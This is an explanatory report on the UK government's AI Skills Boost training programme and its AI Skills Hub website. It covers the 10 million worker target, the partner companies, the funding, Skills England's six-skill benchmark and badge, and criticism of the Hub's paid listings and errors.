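# The UK's free AI training for every adult and its target of 10 million workers by 2030

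## What the government announced and how the programme grew

AI Skills Boost is a programme run by the UK government and a group of companies that aims to train 10 million workers to use artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030. It consists mainly of short online courses that companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM write and offer for free. Liz Kendall, who then ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), opened the courses to every adult in the country on 28 January 2026, the day she gave a speech at Bloomberg's London headquarters.

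Adults choose a course on a website called the AI Skills Hub. The shortest take less than 20 minutes. Learners practise everyday uses of AI tools, such as drafting text, creating content and doing administrative work, and those who finish one of the selected courses receive a virtual "AI foundations badge". There were 14 such courses at the launch, according to techUK (2026), the trade association for British technology companies. Each had to match a list of basic AI skills for work written by Skills England, a government agency. Any adult may take a course, whether or not they have a job, but the target of 10 million is for workers.

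Kendall's stated aim was to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of rich democracies. In *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, the press release for the speech, her department put the possible gain from wider use of AI at up to £140 billion a year and cited research in which only 21% of UK workers felt confident using AI at work. It also called the programme the biggest targeted training scheme since Harold Wilson's government started the Open University, the distance-learning university, in the 1960s. In a footnote to that claim, it compared the roughly 2 million people who hold Open University degrees with the 10 million workers the programme aims to reach. The 10 million figure is still a target, and a course may last 20 minutes, far less than a degree takes.

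### From 7.5 million workers to 10 million

The programme was seven months old by then. Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time, had announced it on 9 June 2025 at London Tech Week, an annual industry event, with a target of 7.5 million workers by 2030. Eleven companies signed up. According to the UK government's *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*, they promised to make free training materials widely available to workers in businesses of every size over the next five years. The training would cover chatbots and large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots), and courses for particular industries, from healthcare to manufacturing, would follow. Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, was to meet the companies that week to agree terms of reference, and they would then meet regularly to track progress. The chipmaker Nvidia also backed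 Starmer's skills drive that day, but through separate agreements on AI talent and research, and it is not one of the eleven.

In January 2026 thirteen more organisations joined, and PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, appeared on the list as "delivery partner".

| Joined | Partners |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce, SAS |
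| January 2026: companies | Cisco, Cognizant, Multiverse, Pax8 |
| January 2026: business associations | British Chambers of Commerce, Confederation of British Industry (CBI), Federation of Small Businesses, Institute of Directors, techUK |
| January 2026: public sector | Department for Education, Department for Work and Pensions, Local Government Association, NHS |
| January 2026: delivery partner | PwC |
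| June 2026 | Adobe, Enterprise Nation, ICAEW and Pearson, among others |

The government credited the higher target to these new partners. It mentioned public sector bodies, business associations and industry partners in general, and singled out the NHS, Britain's biggest employer. Most of the new partners can help by promoting the training. Louise Gittins, who chairs the Local Government Association, said that councils could encourage people to take the courses. Naomi Weir of the CBI offered to point members towards resources and to help business leaders learn from one another. Some partners also have experience of providing training, such as Cisco, which has run digital skills courses in the UK since 1998. On the whole, though, the government raised its target because more people would now hear about the training. That is a reasonable ground for expecting more learners but a poor basis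 for a specific number, and the announcement did not estimate how many of the extra 2.5 million workers each partner would supply.

At least 2 million of the 10 million are to be workers at small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees. The government set this target because small firms lag behind larger ones in using AI. According to official statistics, 24.3% of businesses with fewer than ten employees use it, compared with 44.4% of those with 250 or more. Several of the new partners have small firms as members or customers. One is the Federation of Small Businesses, whose policy chair, Tina McKenzie, said 46% of small businesses lack the skills or knowledge to use AI well.

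The target rose by a third, from 7.5 million to 10 million workers, a smaller increase than the government's percentages suggest. In June 2025 the government described 7.5 million as around 20% of the UK workforce, and in January 2026 it described 10 million as nearly a third. Those shares must be based on different workforce totals, since 7.5 million is 20% of 37.5 million people, and 10 million is nearly a third of a little over 30 million.

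Some partners were still using the earlier target of 7.5 million workers on the day of Kendall's speech. PwC (2026) gave that figure when it announced its own appointment, and so did the UK heads of Accenture and Salesforce, in statements printed in the government release that announced 10 million. They most likely wrote their statements before the target changed, which would make the increase a late decision, though nobody involved has said so.

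Sources also disagree about when the target was raised to 10 million. The main text of DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* (2026) attributes that target to Starmer's speech of June 2025, while Enterprise Nation, a support network for small businesses, later placed the increase at London Tech Week in June 2026. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026), the short notice that introduces DSIT's document, gives the correct sequence. The target was 7.5 million in June 2025, and Kendall announced the increase in January 2026.

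### The programme and the website

The AI Skills Hub began separately from the programme to train millions of people. Innovate UK, the public agency that funds business innovation, launched it with PwC's support on 16 June 2025, a week after Starmer's speech. PwC's *Innovate UK Launches AI Skills Hub to turbocharge growth in critical industries* (2025) describes a platform for four industries: agriculture and food processing; construction; the creative industries; and transport, logistics and warehousing. In research PwC carried out beforehand, more than 73% of employers in those industries reported skills shortages in areas that included AI systems, AI ethics and machine learning. They said cost and the difficulty of finding suitable training were bigger obstacles than reluctant staff.

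The Hub was meant to make training easier to find by bringing scattered courses together in one place. It would also connect employers with sellers of training and technology, and "create sales channels for AI technology partners". It started small, with just over 2,000 people registering and starting to learn in the seven months to late January 2026, according to PwC. By then the site linked to more than 660 courses, and PwC and its colleagues had held more than 65 events in cities including Cardiff, Belfast, Glasgow and Bradford.

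In January 2026 the government joined the two projects. It relaunched the Hub as the place where any adult could find the new foundation courses, and dropped the restriction to four industries. The Hub is a website that lists courses and links to the companies that run them. AI Skills Boost is the programme with the 10 million target, and the government also uses the name for the selected foundation courses on the site. People have often used the two names interchangeably since the relaunch.

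Much of the programme takes place outside the AI Skills Hub website. In January the government announced that its partners had delivered one million courses since June 2025. That figure covered training that the eleven founding companies had given anywhere in the UK, to their customers and their own staff. The Hub had about 2,000 learners at that point, so almost none of the training can have come through it. People can therefore count towards AI Skills Boost without ever visiting the Hub. The Hub also lists advanced courses that carry no foundations badge.

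### Who does what

Four public or publicly contracted bodies took part in the January launch. DSIT led the programme, set the target, recruited the partners and collected their figures for completed courses. It said the programme had three aims: to help workers adapt to workplaces where AI tools are common, to direct support to the groups that most need it, and to spread the use of AI across the economy to raise productivity.

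Skills England is a newer body, whose board the Department for Education announced in June 2025. It generally identifies skills shortages and shapes training policy with employers. For this programme it wrote the benchmark, the list of AI foundation skills that a course must cover, but it does not teach anyone. The agency's chair, Phil Smith, also co-chairs the Digital Skills Council. Smith (2026), in *AI Skills Boost*, said the work was needed because too many people in the UK lack the digital and AI skills that jobs require. In the press release, he said the agency worked with technology companies to make sure that the chosen courses were good enough for employers.

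UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of research. Its business arm, Innovate UK, contributed the Hub. PwC designed the site with Innovate UK and, as delivery partner, also does related work under a publicly funded contract. The companies that wrote the courses own them.

### What the £187 million and the £27 million are for

Both of the programme's big announcements came with sums of money attached, and it would be natural to assume that the money pays for the courses. It does not. Starmer announced the training partnership alongside TechFirst, a £187 million government programme that is mostly for school pupils and university students. The original plan divided TechFirst into four strands:

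- TechYouth (£24 million), to give a million secondary school students over three years the chance to learn about technology and technology careers.
- TechGrad (£96.8 million), for undergraduate scholarships for 1,000 students a year, along with some master's places.
- TechExpert (£48.4 million), for extra funding of up to £10,000 each for 500 doctoral students.
- TechLocal (£18 million), for seed funding to help regional innovators and small businesses develop products and adopt AI.

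By January 2026 TechLocal had a larger budget and a different purpose. Kendall announced £27 million over four years to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs and to pay for new AI degrees and graduate traineeships. The TechFirst total was still £187 million, so the additional £9 million presumably came from its other strands. UK employers and education providers compete for the money. According to techUK, an organisation in the local jobs competition can apply for up to £225,000 to run a project lasting six to nine months, and assessors consider the number and quality of the jobs it would create and how many women it would help into work.

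TechLocal spends £27 million on about a thousand jobs and some new degrees and traineeships. At that rate, 10 million workers would cost the government hundreds of billions of pounds. AI Skills Boost can aim to reach so many people only because each learner costs the state almost nothing. Public money pays for the Hub, but Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, told Parliament on 20 April 2026 that industry partners deliver the courses "at no cost to government", in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

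In June 2026, the government also launched a £200 million fund to improve AI skills in businesses and help them adopt the technology. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) covered the launch in the same week that new partners joined AI Skills Boost, but the two measures are separate. In October, TechFirst's partners pledged more than 10,000 learning and work-experience opportunities over three years, as reported in EconoTimes' *UK TechFirst Partners Pledge More Than 10,000 Youth Opportunities* (2026).

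### New partners and a new government

More organisations joined the programme at London Tech Week in June 2026. Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, became a "strategic partner" and agreed to put its courses on the Hub for free. Pearson, the education company, will contribute expertise in assessment and digital credentials, according to Training Industry (2026), which should help learners show employers what they have learned. ICAEW (2026), the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, and Enterprise Nation also announced that they had become strategic partners. The target stayed at 10 million this time.

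In a written answer published by UK Parliament (2026) on 5 June, just before that event, the government gave the latest number of people registered on the Hub and promised that "a further progress update will be shared shortly". Partners did receive some newer data, because Enterprise Nation's announcement that month included a total for completed courses up to April 2026, whereas the course total in the written answer ran only to January. The government does not appear to have published the update by December.

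By then DSIT, the department that made the promise, no longer existed. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished it while appointing his first cabinet. Kendall left the technology brief and nobody succeeded her, so the UK no longer has a technology secretary. The nearest equivalents are two ministers, Jonathan Reynolds and Narayan. Reynolds runs the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which took over much of DSIT's work. Narayan became minister for AI and now attends cabinet, a promotion that Stanciuc (2026) presented as a first for the post in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*. However, Ball (2026) pointed out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that he is not a full cabinet member.

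It is not entirely clear which department now runs AI Skills Boost. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the official account of the reorganisation, the Cabinet Office took charge of AI strategy and of AI adoption in the public sector. Ball reports that the business department is responsible for AI adoption and preparedness in the wider economy. The programme is meant to train nurses and council staff as well as shop owners, so it falls under both remits, and the Cabinet Office did not mention it by name. Ball doubted whether the AI minister would oversee much of the divided work from day to day. In practice the two departments seem to be sharing the programme. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026), a November press release on AI training, was issued jointly with the business department and included statements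 from Narayan and from Kate Dearden, the Minister for the Future of Work.

Burnham's government has kept the target and its 2030 deadline. The clearest evidence is a passing mention near the end of a UK government release from 25 August 2026, *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work*, where officials wrote that the government "works to equip 10 million UK workers with AI skills by 2030".

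The schemes the new government has announced itself are smaller and more intensive, and many are in Barnsley, a South Yorkshire town that became the UK's first "Tech Town" in February 2026. One offers six months of training with paid work placements, and its first learners start in early 2027. Four others share just over £800,000 from an AI Upskilling Challenge Fund. One of these four provides mobile training units for hospital and social care staff. Another will teach 140 people at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms to use AI for quotes, tenders and safety paperwork, with tools built around each firm's documents.

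## What the foundation courses teach and what the badge certifies

The companies that wrote the free courses chose their own content, examples and length, but a course must cover all six skills in Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) before it can carry the government's badge. The benchmark is only a few hundred words long and lists two skills in each of three domains.

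| Domain | Skill | Example at work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Writing clear instructions for AI tools | Asking a chatbot for a half-page summary of a report, written for customers |
| Technical | Using AI tools to support routine processes and tasks | Drafting messages or organising information |
| Non-technical | Using simple software that automates work tasks | Sending reminders automatically, without writing code |
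| Non-technical | Adjusting how an AI tool works to get better results | Changing the tone of its writing, or its privacy and safety settings |
| Responsible or ethical | Understanding the risks and consequences associated with AI use | Deciding when to rely on an AI tool and when to use one's own judgement |
| Responsible or ethical | Analysing information using AI tools | Checking an answer for errors, or reading a trend from an AI dashboard |

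The first example is only an illustration, and the rest follow Skills England's own.

The domains overlap. Skills England classes drafting messages with AI as a technical skill and setting up automatic reminders as a non-technical one, although the reminders are arguably harder. It put data analysis under responsible use because it says analysis includes checking AI output for accuracy and spotting errors. Those two habits probably do more than anything else on the list to help workers avoid trouble, but they are easy to miss because the skill's title mentions only analysing information. A provider could teach people to find trends in a spreadsheet with AI and plausibly claim to have covered the skill without teaching them to check the result.

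Skills England's benchmark also does not specify how well a person must do any of this, and it has no minimum course length, test or pass mark. It works more like a syllabus, listing topics for course writers to include, than like the measured level that the word "benchmark" usually implies.

It also applies only to England, whereas the courses are open to adults across the UK. Education is devolved, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own training systems. Adults there can earn the same badge, but an English agency set the standard behind it. This makes little practical difference for an informal badge, but it would matter more if colleges or employers outside England wanted to build the badge into their own schemes.

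### Where the six skills came from

Skills England developed the list from a report it had published three months earlier, *AI skills for the UK workforce* (Ameen, 2025). The report covered ten sectors, from construction to defence, and drew on six national workshops, a roundtable of senior policy experts and desk research. Nisreen Ameen, an academic at Royal Holloway, University of London, found six persistent barriers to AI training. Two of these were that employers, teachers and learners use the term "AI skills" to mean different things, and that many employers, especially small ones, do not know which AI skills their staff need. A short public list is a sensible response to both problems.

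Ameen's report included the AI Skills Framework, a grid that sorts AI skills by domain and by job level (entry, middle and managerial). The benchmark keeps the three domains but drops the job levels, so the same six skills apply to a receptionist and a finance director. Smith wrote that the agency developed the list with industry experts and also took inspiration from two other tools in the report, a nine-stage model of how organisations adopt AI and a checklist for employers.

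Skills England does not appear to have published its reasons for choosing these six skills from the framework. The research behind the framework is mainly expert opinion about what workers need. Relying on expert opinion is a normal way to write a training standard, but it doesn't show that people who learn the six skills do their jobs better. The agency also chose the six itself, since Ameen presented the report's opinions as the author's and not necessarily those of Skills England.

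### How Skills England checked the courses

The public knows the standard and the result, but little about how the courses were checked. Smith wrote that the agency "assessed" the chosen courses against the benchmark, while the UK government said "checked" in its press release. Neither explained who did the checking, whether they took the courses or read outlines of them, how much teaching on a skill counts as covering it, or whether any course failed. Skills England published the benchmark on the day the courses launched, so the checking was over before anyone outside the programme could read the final standard.

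It is also unclear whether the standard or the courses came first. Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work* (2026), the page that introduces the benchmark, said that companies were using the list to create courses. Sage, the accounting-software company, does describe its course as created for the Hub. But IBM already ran a large free training platform, SkillsBuild, and its UK chief executive, Leon Butler, said in the launch announcement that the company was "delighted to be accredited and aligned with the Skills England Framework". This sounds as if IBM matched existing material to the list. "Accredited" is a stronger word than any the government used. It usually means that an outside body has approved a course through a formal process, whereas the government claimed only a check.

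The government has not described any later checks either. In April 2026, an MP asked how it assesses outside companies that deliver government-funded AI training. Narayan's answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, described monitoring and evaluation for courses that the state pays for, such as Skills Bootcamps (intensive courses for adults) and digital apprenticeships. He wrote only that the government "continues to track delivery" of AI Skills Boost, whose courses cost it nothing. A company that rewrites its course may have to show that the new version still covers all six skills, but no published rule requires it.

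### The fourteen courses

The 14 courses at the launch took between 20 minutes and nine hours, according to The Independent's *How to sign up for the UK government’s free AI courses scheme* (2026). The Hub advertised "20 minutes to a day". The government did not list the course titles in its announcement, and Patel (2026) reported in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’* that visitors had to create an account before seeing the catalogue. In Content Design London's *AI Skills Hub*, a review of the website by professional writers and designers, one reviewer complained that first-time visitors could not find out what they would learn or be able to do differently afterwards.

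Press coverage and the companies' own pages identify five of the foundation courses by title:

- *Introduction to Generative AI*, from Google
- *Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence*, from Accenture
- *Getting started with AI*, from IBM
- *Learn AI for Business Success*, from Microsoft and the online business school Founderz
- *AI Fundamentals for Business*, from Sage

The first four come from *Free AI classes now open to every UK adult* (Wade, 2026), though it is not entirely clear from the wording whether all four carry the badge. They match the four companies Smith named as course developers. According to The Independent, Amazon also helped build the courses. Its introduction to generative AI may be among the other nine. Patel mentions that course and two other free beginner courses on the Hub, one on Google's Gemini for office work and one from the Alan Turing Institute on the mathematics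 of machine learning. The mathematics course would be an odd fit for a list about everyday office tasks.

According to Wade, the courses together cover the history of AI, how to write prompts (the instructions a user types into an AI tool) and how to use AI in everyday work. *Free AI training for all adults* (Marjoribanks, 2026), a guide for Scottish accountants, also lists AI agents and the risks and ethics of using AI. How much of this a learner covers depends on the course they pick.

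Google's *Introduction to Generative AI* is one of the short courses. The University of British Columbia in Canada recommends a course with this title to its students. It is a "microlearning" lesson, short enough for one sitting, and includes Google's tools for building AI applications. A lesson like this could easily touch on the risks of AI, such as chatbots giving false answers, and it might include a few sample instructions. That would cover one or two of the six skills. Nothing in the description suggests that learners automate a task, adjust a tool's settings or use AI to analyse information, and building applications is not on Skills England's list. Google may have added material for the Hub, and Wade counts the course among the "meatier" ones on offer.

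Accenture's free online course is much longer, spread over three weeks, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a European Union website that lists digital training. It introduces AI and covers its past, present and future, its potential in the workplace, how people and AI work together, and the skills that jobs will need. The course is for people who want to start work, change career or become more entrepreneurial. It is most relevant to understanding the consequences of AI, and partly relevant to using AI for routine work. The description doesn't mention writing instructions, changing settings, automating tasks or checking output, so the extra time seems to go on background knowledge more than on practice.

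Both descriptions come from outside the Hub, and catalogue entries leave a lot out. But the descriptions suggest that the courses emphasise different things from the benchmark, although every course with the badge is meant to cover all six skills. Either the companies adapted their courses for the programme or Skills England accepted a brief mention of a skill as coverage. A published table showing where each course teaches each skill would settle the question and would not take long to produce.

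Sage's course looks closer to the list. It uses business scenarios to show where AI can help with productivity and decisions, and when people should not use it. Sage advises small firms to have the whole team take a foundation course so that everyone starts with the same understanding. As an example of the benefits, it describes how Tyne Chease, a food company, used Sage's software to automate part of its invoice chasing. Sage says customers paid up to seven days sooner and the firm saved around 14 hours of administrative work a week. This illustrates the automation skill well, but it is Sage's account of its own product, not a result of the course.

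### What the badge certifies

A learner earns the badge by finishing one course that covers all six skills. The Independent wrote that the Hub invited users to complete "14 free modules", but the badge requires only one. Skills England does not require an exam, a piece of work or an identity check. Companies may include quizzes in their courses, but Skills England does not require learners to pass them to earn the badge. Holders can display the badge on a CV, on LinkedIn or in an email signature.

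Skills England has made two claims about the badge that go beyond this rule. Smith wrote that it confirms holders "have learned all the AI foundation skills". The benchmark goes further and presents the courses and badges as evidence for employers that a worker uses simple AI tools safely, effectively and responsibly. Finishing a course is not enough evidence for either claim, because a person can reach the end of an online lesson without learning much, and can learn what a good instruction looks like without being able to write one.

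Smith's claim is hardest to believe for the shortest course. In 20 minutes, it can spend at most three minutes and 20 seconds on each of the six skills, and that leaves no time for an introduction. That may be enough to learn that AI tools make mistakes, or where to find the privacy settings, but not to write an instruction, see what is wrong with the result and try again, and then do the same for automation and data analysis. A well-made 20-minute course could tell a beginner about each skill and show an example, but the claim is not credible if "learned" means that the person can now do six new things at work.

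The nine-hour course leads to the same badge as the 20-minute course but allows an hour and a half per skill, 27 times as long. An employer who wants to know what a job applicant has studied would therefore have to ask which course they took.

Learning News, a trade publication for corporate trainers, compares the badge to a first-aid qualification or a health and safety certificate, which new staff may already hold when they start a job. That fairly describes how people may use the badge, but nobody watches a badge holder use AI, whereas a workplace first-aid course normally ends with the trainer watching each learner perform the techniques. The government plans to measure whether skills improve, though not person by person. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who answers for the government in the House of Lords, wrote in an April 2026 answer on the Hub's value for money that it would use surveys.

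### How the badge compares with a qualification

In England, a regulated qualification has an official level, an awarding body responsible for it and an assessment that a learner can fail. The AI foundations badge has none of these. The nearest regulated equivalents are the Essential Digital Skills qualifications, which teach adults the basics of using computers and the internet. In the 2024/25 academic year, adults in England enrolled on them 23,930 times and achieved them 19,320 times, according to *Digital Technology*, a parliamentary answer by the junior education minister Josh MacAlister (2026). About a fifth of enrolments had not led to a qualification, whether because learners failed, left or were still studying.

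Awarding bodies base those qualifications on national standards for digital skills. Sue Pember, policy lead at HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told Patel that the new courses raised questions about "consistency, progression and value" because it was "unclear how they align to national digital skills standards". The benchmark does not specify what a learner should already know or what to study next. A person who struggles with email attachments cannot tell from it whether to start with AI or with basic computer skills, and a college cannot tell what a badge holder can skip. Ameen had already named low digital literacy and poor progression between courses as barriers to AI training.

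Patel also printed Smith's assurance about the quality of the courses, but it does not address the point. The government has a better answer on progression, because Hub users can create a learning profile and follow tailored courses beyond the foundations. How the badge relates to the national standards is still unclear.

*How to be work-ready in the age of AI* (2026), published by FutureDotNow, an organisation that promotes digital skills at work, describes a trial for jobseekers in South-West England, run with Accenture and the training provider Cosmic. Tutors taught 25 practical work tasks from a version of the Essential Digital Skills Framework that includes AI. Learners attended workshops, had individual coaching and earned digital badges endorsed by City & Guilds, a long-established awarding body. This takes far more staff time than a free online course, but the companies behind AI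 Skills Boost could use the same list of tasks.

### The Level 4 apprenticeship

Skills England also designed a much more demanding course in the same field, the AI and automation practitioner apprenticeship. It became available in December 2025, and the agency announced its launch to employers in every sector in March 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation practitioner (level 4)*, the government's Find apprenticeship training page for employers, 31 training providers offer it.

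| | AI foundations badge | Level 4 apprenticeship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 minutes to nine hours | 18 months |
| Official level | None | Level 4, equal to a higher national certificate |
| Content | Six skills | 29 items of knowledge, 29 skills and six behaviours |
| How a learner earns it | Finishing one course | Training while employed, then passing an assessment |
| Government funding per learner | None for the course | Up to £18,000 |

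The benchmark and the apprenticeship cover overlapping subjects, but the apprenticeship goes into more depth. The benchmark includes "writing clear instructions", while apprentices create prompts and refine them through repeated testing. The benchmark also covers simple software for automating tasks, while apprentices map how work passes through an organisation, decide whether automation is worthwhile and connect different programs. On risk, they study data protection and employment law, the sources of bias in AI systems, and people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They also learn to consult the colleagues whose jobs may change, and to report when automation does not improve a process.

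The assessment is different too. Skills England defines the traditional final assessment for apprentices as an independent test of whether a person can do the job they trained for. The agency revised the assessment plan for this apprenticeship in May 2026 as part of wider reforms, according to the version history in its *Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation practitioner*, but apprentices still have to show what they can do.

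Only 500 people had started this route by April 2026, nearly all of them between February and April, according to *Apprentices*, a parliamentary question and the minister's reply (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026). Of those apprentices, 86% had already worked for their employer for more than a year, so firms are mainly using the scheme to retrain existing staff. One of the first apprentices, Toby Jones, works in marketing at the tourism organisation Visit Somerset and hoped to become a "trained expert".

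Skills England's *AI apprenticeship to close digital skills gap holding back millions of workers* (2026) announced a new "apprenticeship unit" in AI. These units last one to 16 weeks and teach working adults a specific set of skills. They suit someone who has finished a foundation course and wants to go further without committing to 18 months of training.

### Simple tools and AI agents

The benchmark covers "simple AI tools", a term Skills England does not define. Most of its examples involve a person asking for something, reading the answer and deciding what to do with it. By late 2026 many workers also use AI agents, which take a goal and carry out the steps themselves, such as opening files, sending messages or running other programs.

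Some of the six skills also apply to agents. Clear instructions matter even more when the system will act on them without asking again, and knowing when to trust AI is as useful with an agent as with a chatbot. Checking is harder, because a worker can correct a chatbot's draft before sending it, but an agent may have already sent the message. The worker has to decide in advance which files and accounts the agent may use and which actions need a person's approval, then review what it did and undo any mistakes. The benchmark does not mention any of this. A course writer could cover some of it under privacy and safety settings, or under risks, but is not required to.

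The programme's partners knew about AI agents from the start. In the January launch announcement, Zahra Bahrololoumi, who runs Salesforce in the UK and Ireland, spoke of equipping workers "to manage autonomous AI agents today". Marjoribanks listed agents among the course topics a few weeks later, so at least some courses seem to go beyond the benchmark. The badge does not show whether its holder took one of those courses. The apprenticeship is better suited to agents. Apprentices learn the principles of human oversight and how to monitor a system for falling performance and security weaknesses. The ITP, a professional body for telecommunications, includes a unit on agents in its version.

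A first course has to leave things out, and it can reasonably start with simple tools, because someone who has never written a prompt is not ready to supervise an agent. But the benchmark was already behind the technology in its first year, and the government plans to use the programme until 2030.

Skills England had not revised the benchmark by June 2026, and no later revision appears to have followed. That month, IBM (2026) added free courses ranging from language models, prompts and ethics for beginners to machine learning for specialists, along with a module for senior leaders. Adobe's courses are also due to join the Hub. IBM did not mention the badge in its announcement, and the government does not appear to have published a new list of the courses that carry it. The benchmark also does not include a review date or an expiry date for the badge, whereas a workplace first-aid certificate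 in Britain lasts three years.

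## What "free" means for learners and for the taxpayer

The 14 foundation courses are free, but most other courses on the AI Skills Hub cost money. Users also have to give some personal data before they can browse. The state pays nothing for the courses, but it paid PwC about £4 million to set up the Hub, study what employers need and promote the training.

### What learners pay

In January the UK government promised every adult "free, newly benchmarked courses" and described the Hub as "a free site" where people could continue beyond the foundations. Both statements are accurate, since the benchmarked courses and a Hub account cost nothing. But the government did not warn that courses beyond the foundations might not be free, and the headline, "Free AI training for all", is easy to read as covering everything on the Hub. At least one supporter, Sue Duke of LinkedIn, seems to have read it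 that way. In a statement printed with the announcement, she praised the Hub for "offering free, high-quality training across every sector".

Patel reviewed the course list for FE Week, a further education newspaper, in the week of the relaunch. The list had more than 590 entries, so the 14 foundation courses made up about one in 40. Around 60% of the courses charged a fee. Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied 137 of the courses and charged for only four. The other numbers in this table are calculated from those figures, so the approximate ones are only as exact as Patel's rounding.

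| Provider | Courses listed | Free | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Google and Amazon | 137 | 133 | 4 |
| Everyone else | about 450 | about 100 | about 350 |
| Total | about 590 | about 235 | about 355 |

About three-quarters of the courses from other providers charged a fee, and more than half of all the free ones came from three American companies. A learner who can't pay has far fewer courses to choose from than the full catalogue suggests.

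Prices vary widely. In Tech Policy Press' *The real cost of the UK's free AI training for all is democracy*, critics listed courses costing thousands of pounds among the site's faults. These were probably master's degrees, since officials said the Hub offered everything from 20-minute modules to full master's degrees. Such prices are normal for a British master's degree, though odd for a site advertised as free.

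The Hub was originally a directory for businesses, where paid courses were reasonable because employers are used to paying for training. In its published contract with PwC, UKRI (2025) asked for open access to training material only "where possible". The paid courses became a problem when the government invited every adult to use the same catalogue and promised free training.

### From the home page to a paid course

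In the first days after the relaunch, the home page linked to the page about the 14 free courses, but reviewers for Content Design London found that the link looked like part of a picture. Visitors who missed it could register and have the site recommend courses. The registration form asked which industry they worked in and offered only the four that the Hub had served in 2025, including the creative industries. One reviewer pointed out that this "isn't 'everyone'".

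The Hub's recommendations could be expensive. evinfo.info's *The new UK AI Skills Hub essentially provides links to advertisements for AI providers* describes a writer's attempt to find free basic training on the site after hearing Kendall promote it on the radio. After a few questions about skills and industry, the Hub suggested two specialist courses, a £750 masterclass in AI film-making and a £590 course in AI advertising. The writer had presumably chosen the creative industries, which would explain the suggestions, and a film-maker might have welcomed them.

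That is one person's experience, and nobody has published figures on how many learners ended up at a paid course. Pember, the HOLEX policy lead, raised the same problem more generally, telling Patel that "within a few clicks users are asked to pay for some modules", which could exclude the people who most need help. Pember also warned that the Hub might become "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses".

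Even free courses took effort to find. On the day of the relaunch, the developer Mahad Kalam wrote a widely shared complaint, *The UK paid £4.1 million for a bookmarks site*. Kalam showed that the enrolment button was tiny, and that visitors who missed it and scrolled down reached a comment section. The button led to the provider's own website, such as Salesforce's training platform Trailhead. Showing the free courses first, with a price beside every other course, would have prevented most of this confusion.

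### The faults that users found

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for artists' rights over the use of their work in AI training, found the best-documented error on 28 January, and Lovelace reported it the same day in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub*. A one-hour course on AI and intellectual property taught learners about "fair use", a rule in American copyright law that allows some use of other people's work without permission. The course explained the four factors that courts weigh in fair use cases, without mentioning that those courts are American. It also taught that AI output may fall within fair use. Britain has a narrower rule called fair dealing, which covers only certain purposes, such as criticism and news reporting. A British firm that relied on the course could have infringed copyright.

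The course came from VinciWorks, a London company that sells online compliance training. Its marketing chief, Shmuli Goldberg, told Lovelace that the company had no agreement with the Hub, had not been consulted, and had written the module for a global audience. Lovelace concluded that the Hub had infringed VinciWorks' rights, but this is uncertain. Copying the module without a licence would be an infringement, while linking to a public page generally is not, and Goldberg described the material as both "posted and linked". VinciWorks is not one of the programme's partners, so the course was almost certainly not among the 14 that Skills England had checked.

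The Telegraph seems to have been the first to report courses that did not exist or that nobody could complete. Its reporters also found courses more than 20 years old and some that required learners to attend workshops in rural Canada, according to evinfo.info's summary. Later critics repeated the finding in stronger terms, and Tech Policy Press mentioned "fake courses". None of these accounts gives a number, so it is unclear whether a handful or a large share of the 590 entries were bad. Dead links are the easiest of these faults to prevent because software can test several hundred links in minutes, whereas someone who knows the law has to check whether a course misstates it.

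Kalam also reported on 28 January that PwC admitted the site did not fully meet accessibility standards. The admission probably came from the accessibility statement that British law requires on public sector websites. Reviewers at Content Design London found that the headings on the page about AI Skills Boost started at the fourth level. People who use screen readers, which read a page aloud, often use headings to move around it, so a broken order can leave them lost. The reviewers also objected to centred text and scattered large purple phrases, which make reading harder for many people. Some of their other complaints were matters of taste, such as a joke about the phrase "on a mission".

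The same reviewers said the site's navigation was circular. They could not tell whether the service was called Skills Boost or Skills Hub, and a Google search returned several competing government pages. Kalam found that the "Skills & Training Gap Analysis" page, linked at the top of the site, was closed to the public. UKRI had ordered both an online tool for assessing training needs and a set of reports on skills gaps, and the page's name could describe either.

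Both Kalam and Content Design London suspected that AI had produced the site, though neither offered evidence beyond its appearance. According to a later ministerial answer, the Hub runs on Invision Community, a commercial product for building online forums. This may explain some of the site's oddities, such as the comment section under every item, which is normal for forum software.

The page for the copyright course disappeared shortly after Lovelace asked about it. That evening a DSIT spokesperson said the department had "temporarily removed" the course while reviewing it "in line with our framework", but did not answer Lovelace's questions about who was responsible for the Hub or whether DSIT had reviewed the content before launch. VinciWorks changed its own module to make clear that fair use is an American doctrine. The government does not appear to have announced fixes for the other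 faults before it began looking for a new website in June.

### Why ministers say the courses cost nothing

Narayan's phrase "at no cost to government", in the answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, is true of the courses, because the companies do not bill the state for them. The government pays for the Hub separately. A week earlier, Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords, in an answer also published by Parallel Parliament, that the Hub contract "has received £4 million".

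The two answers are consistent, but someone who read only Narayan's answer could easily think the whole programme was free to the taxpayer. The programme also uses civil servants' time, including Skills England's work on the benchmark and the course checks. The government does not appear to have published a figure for that time.

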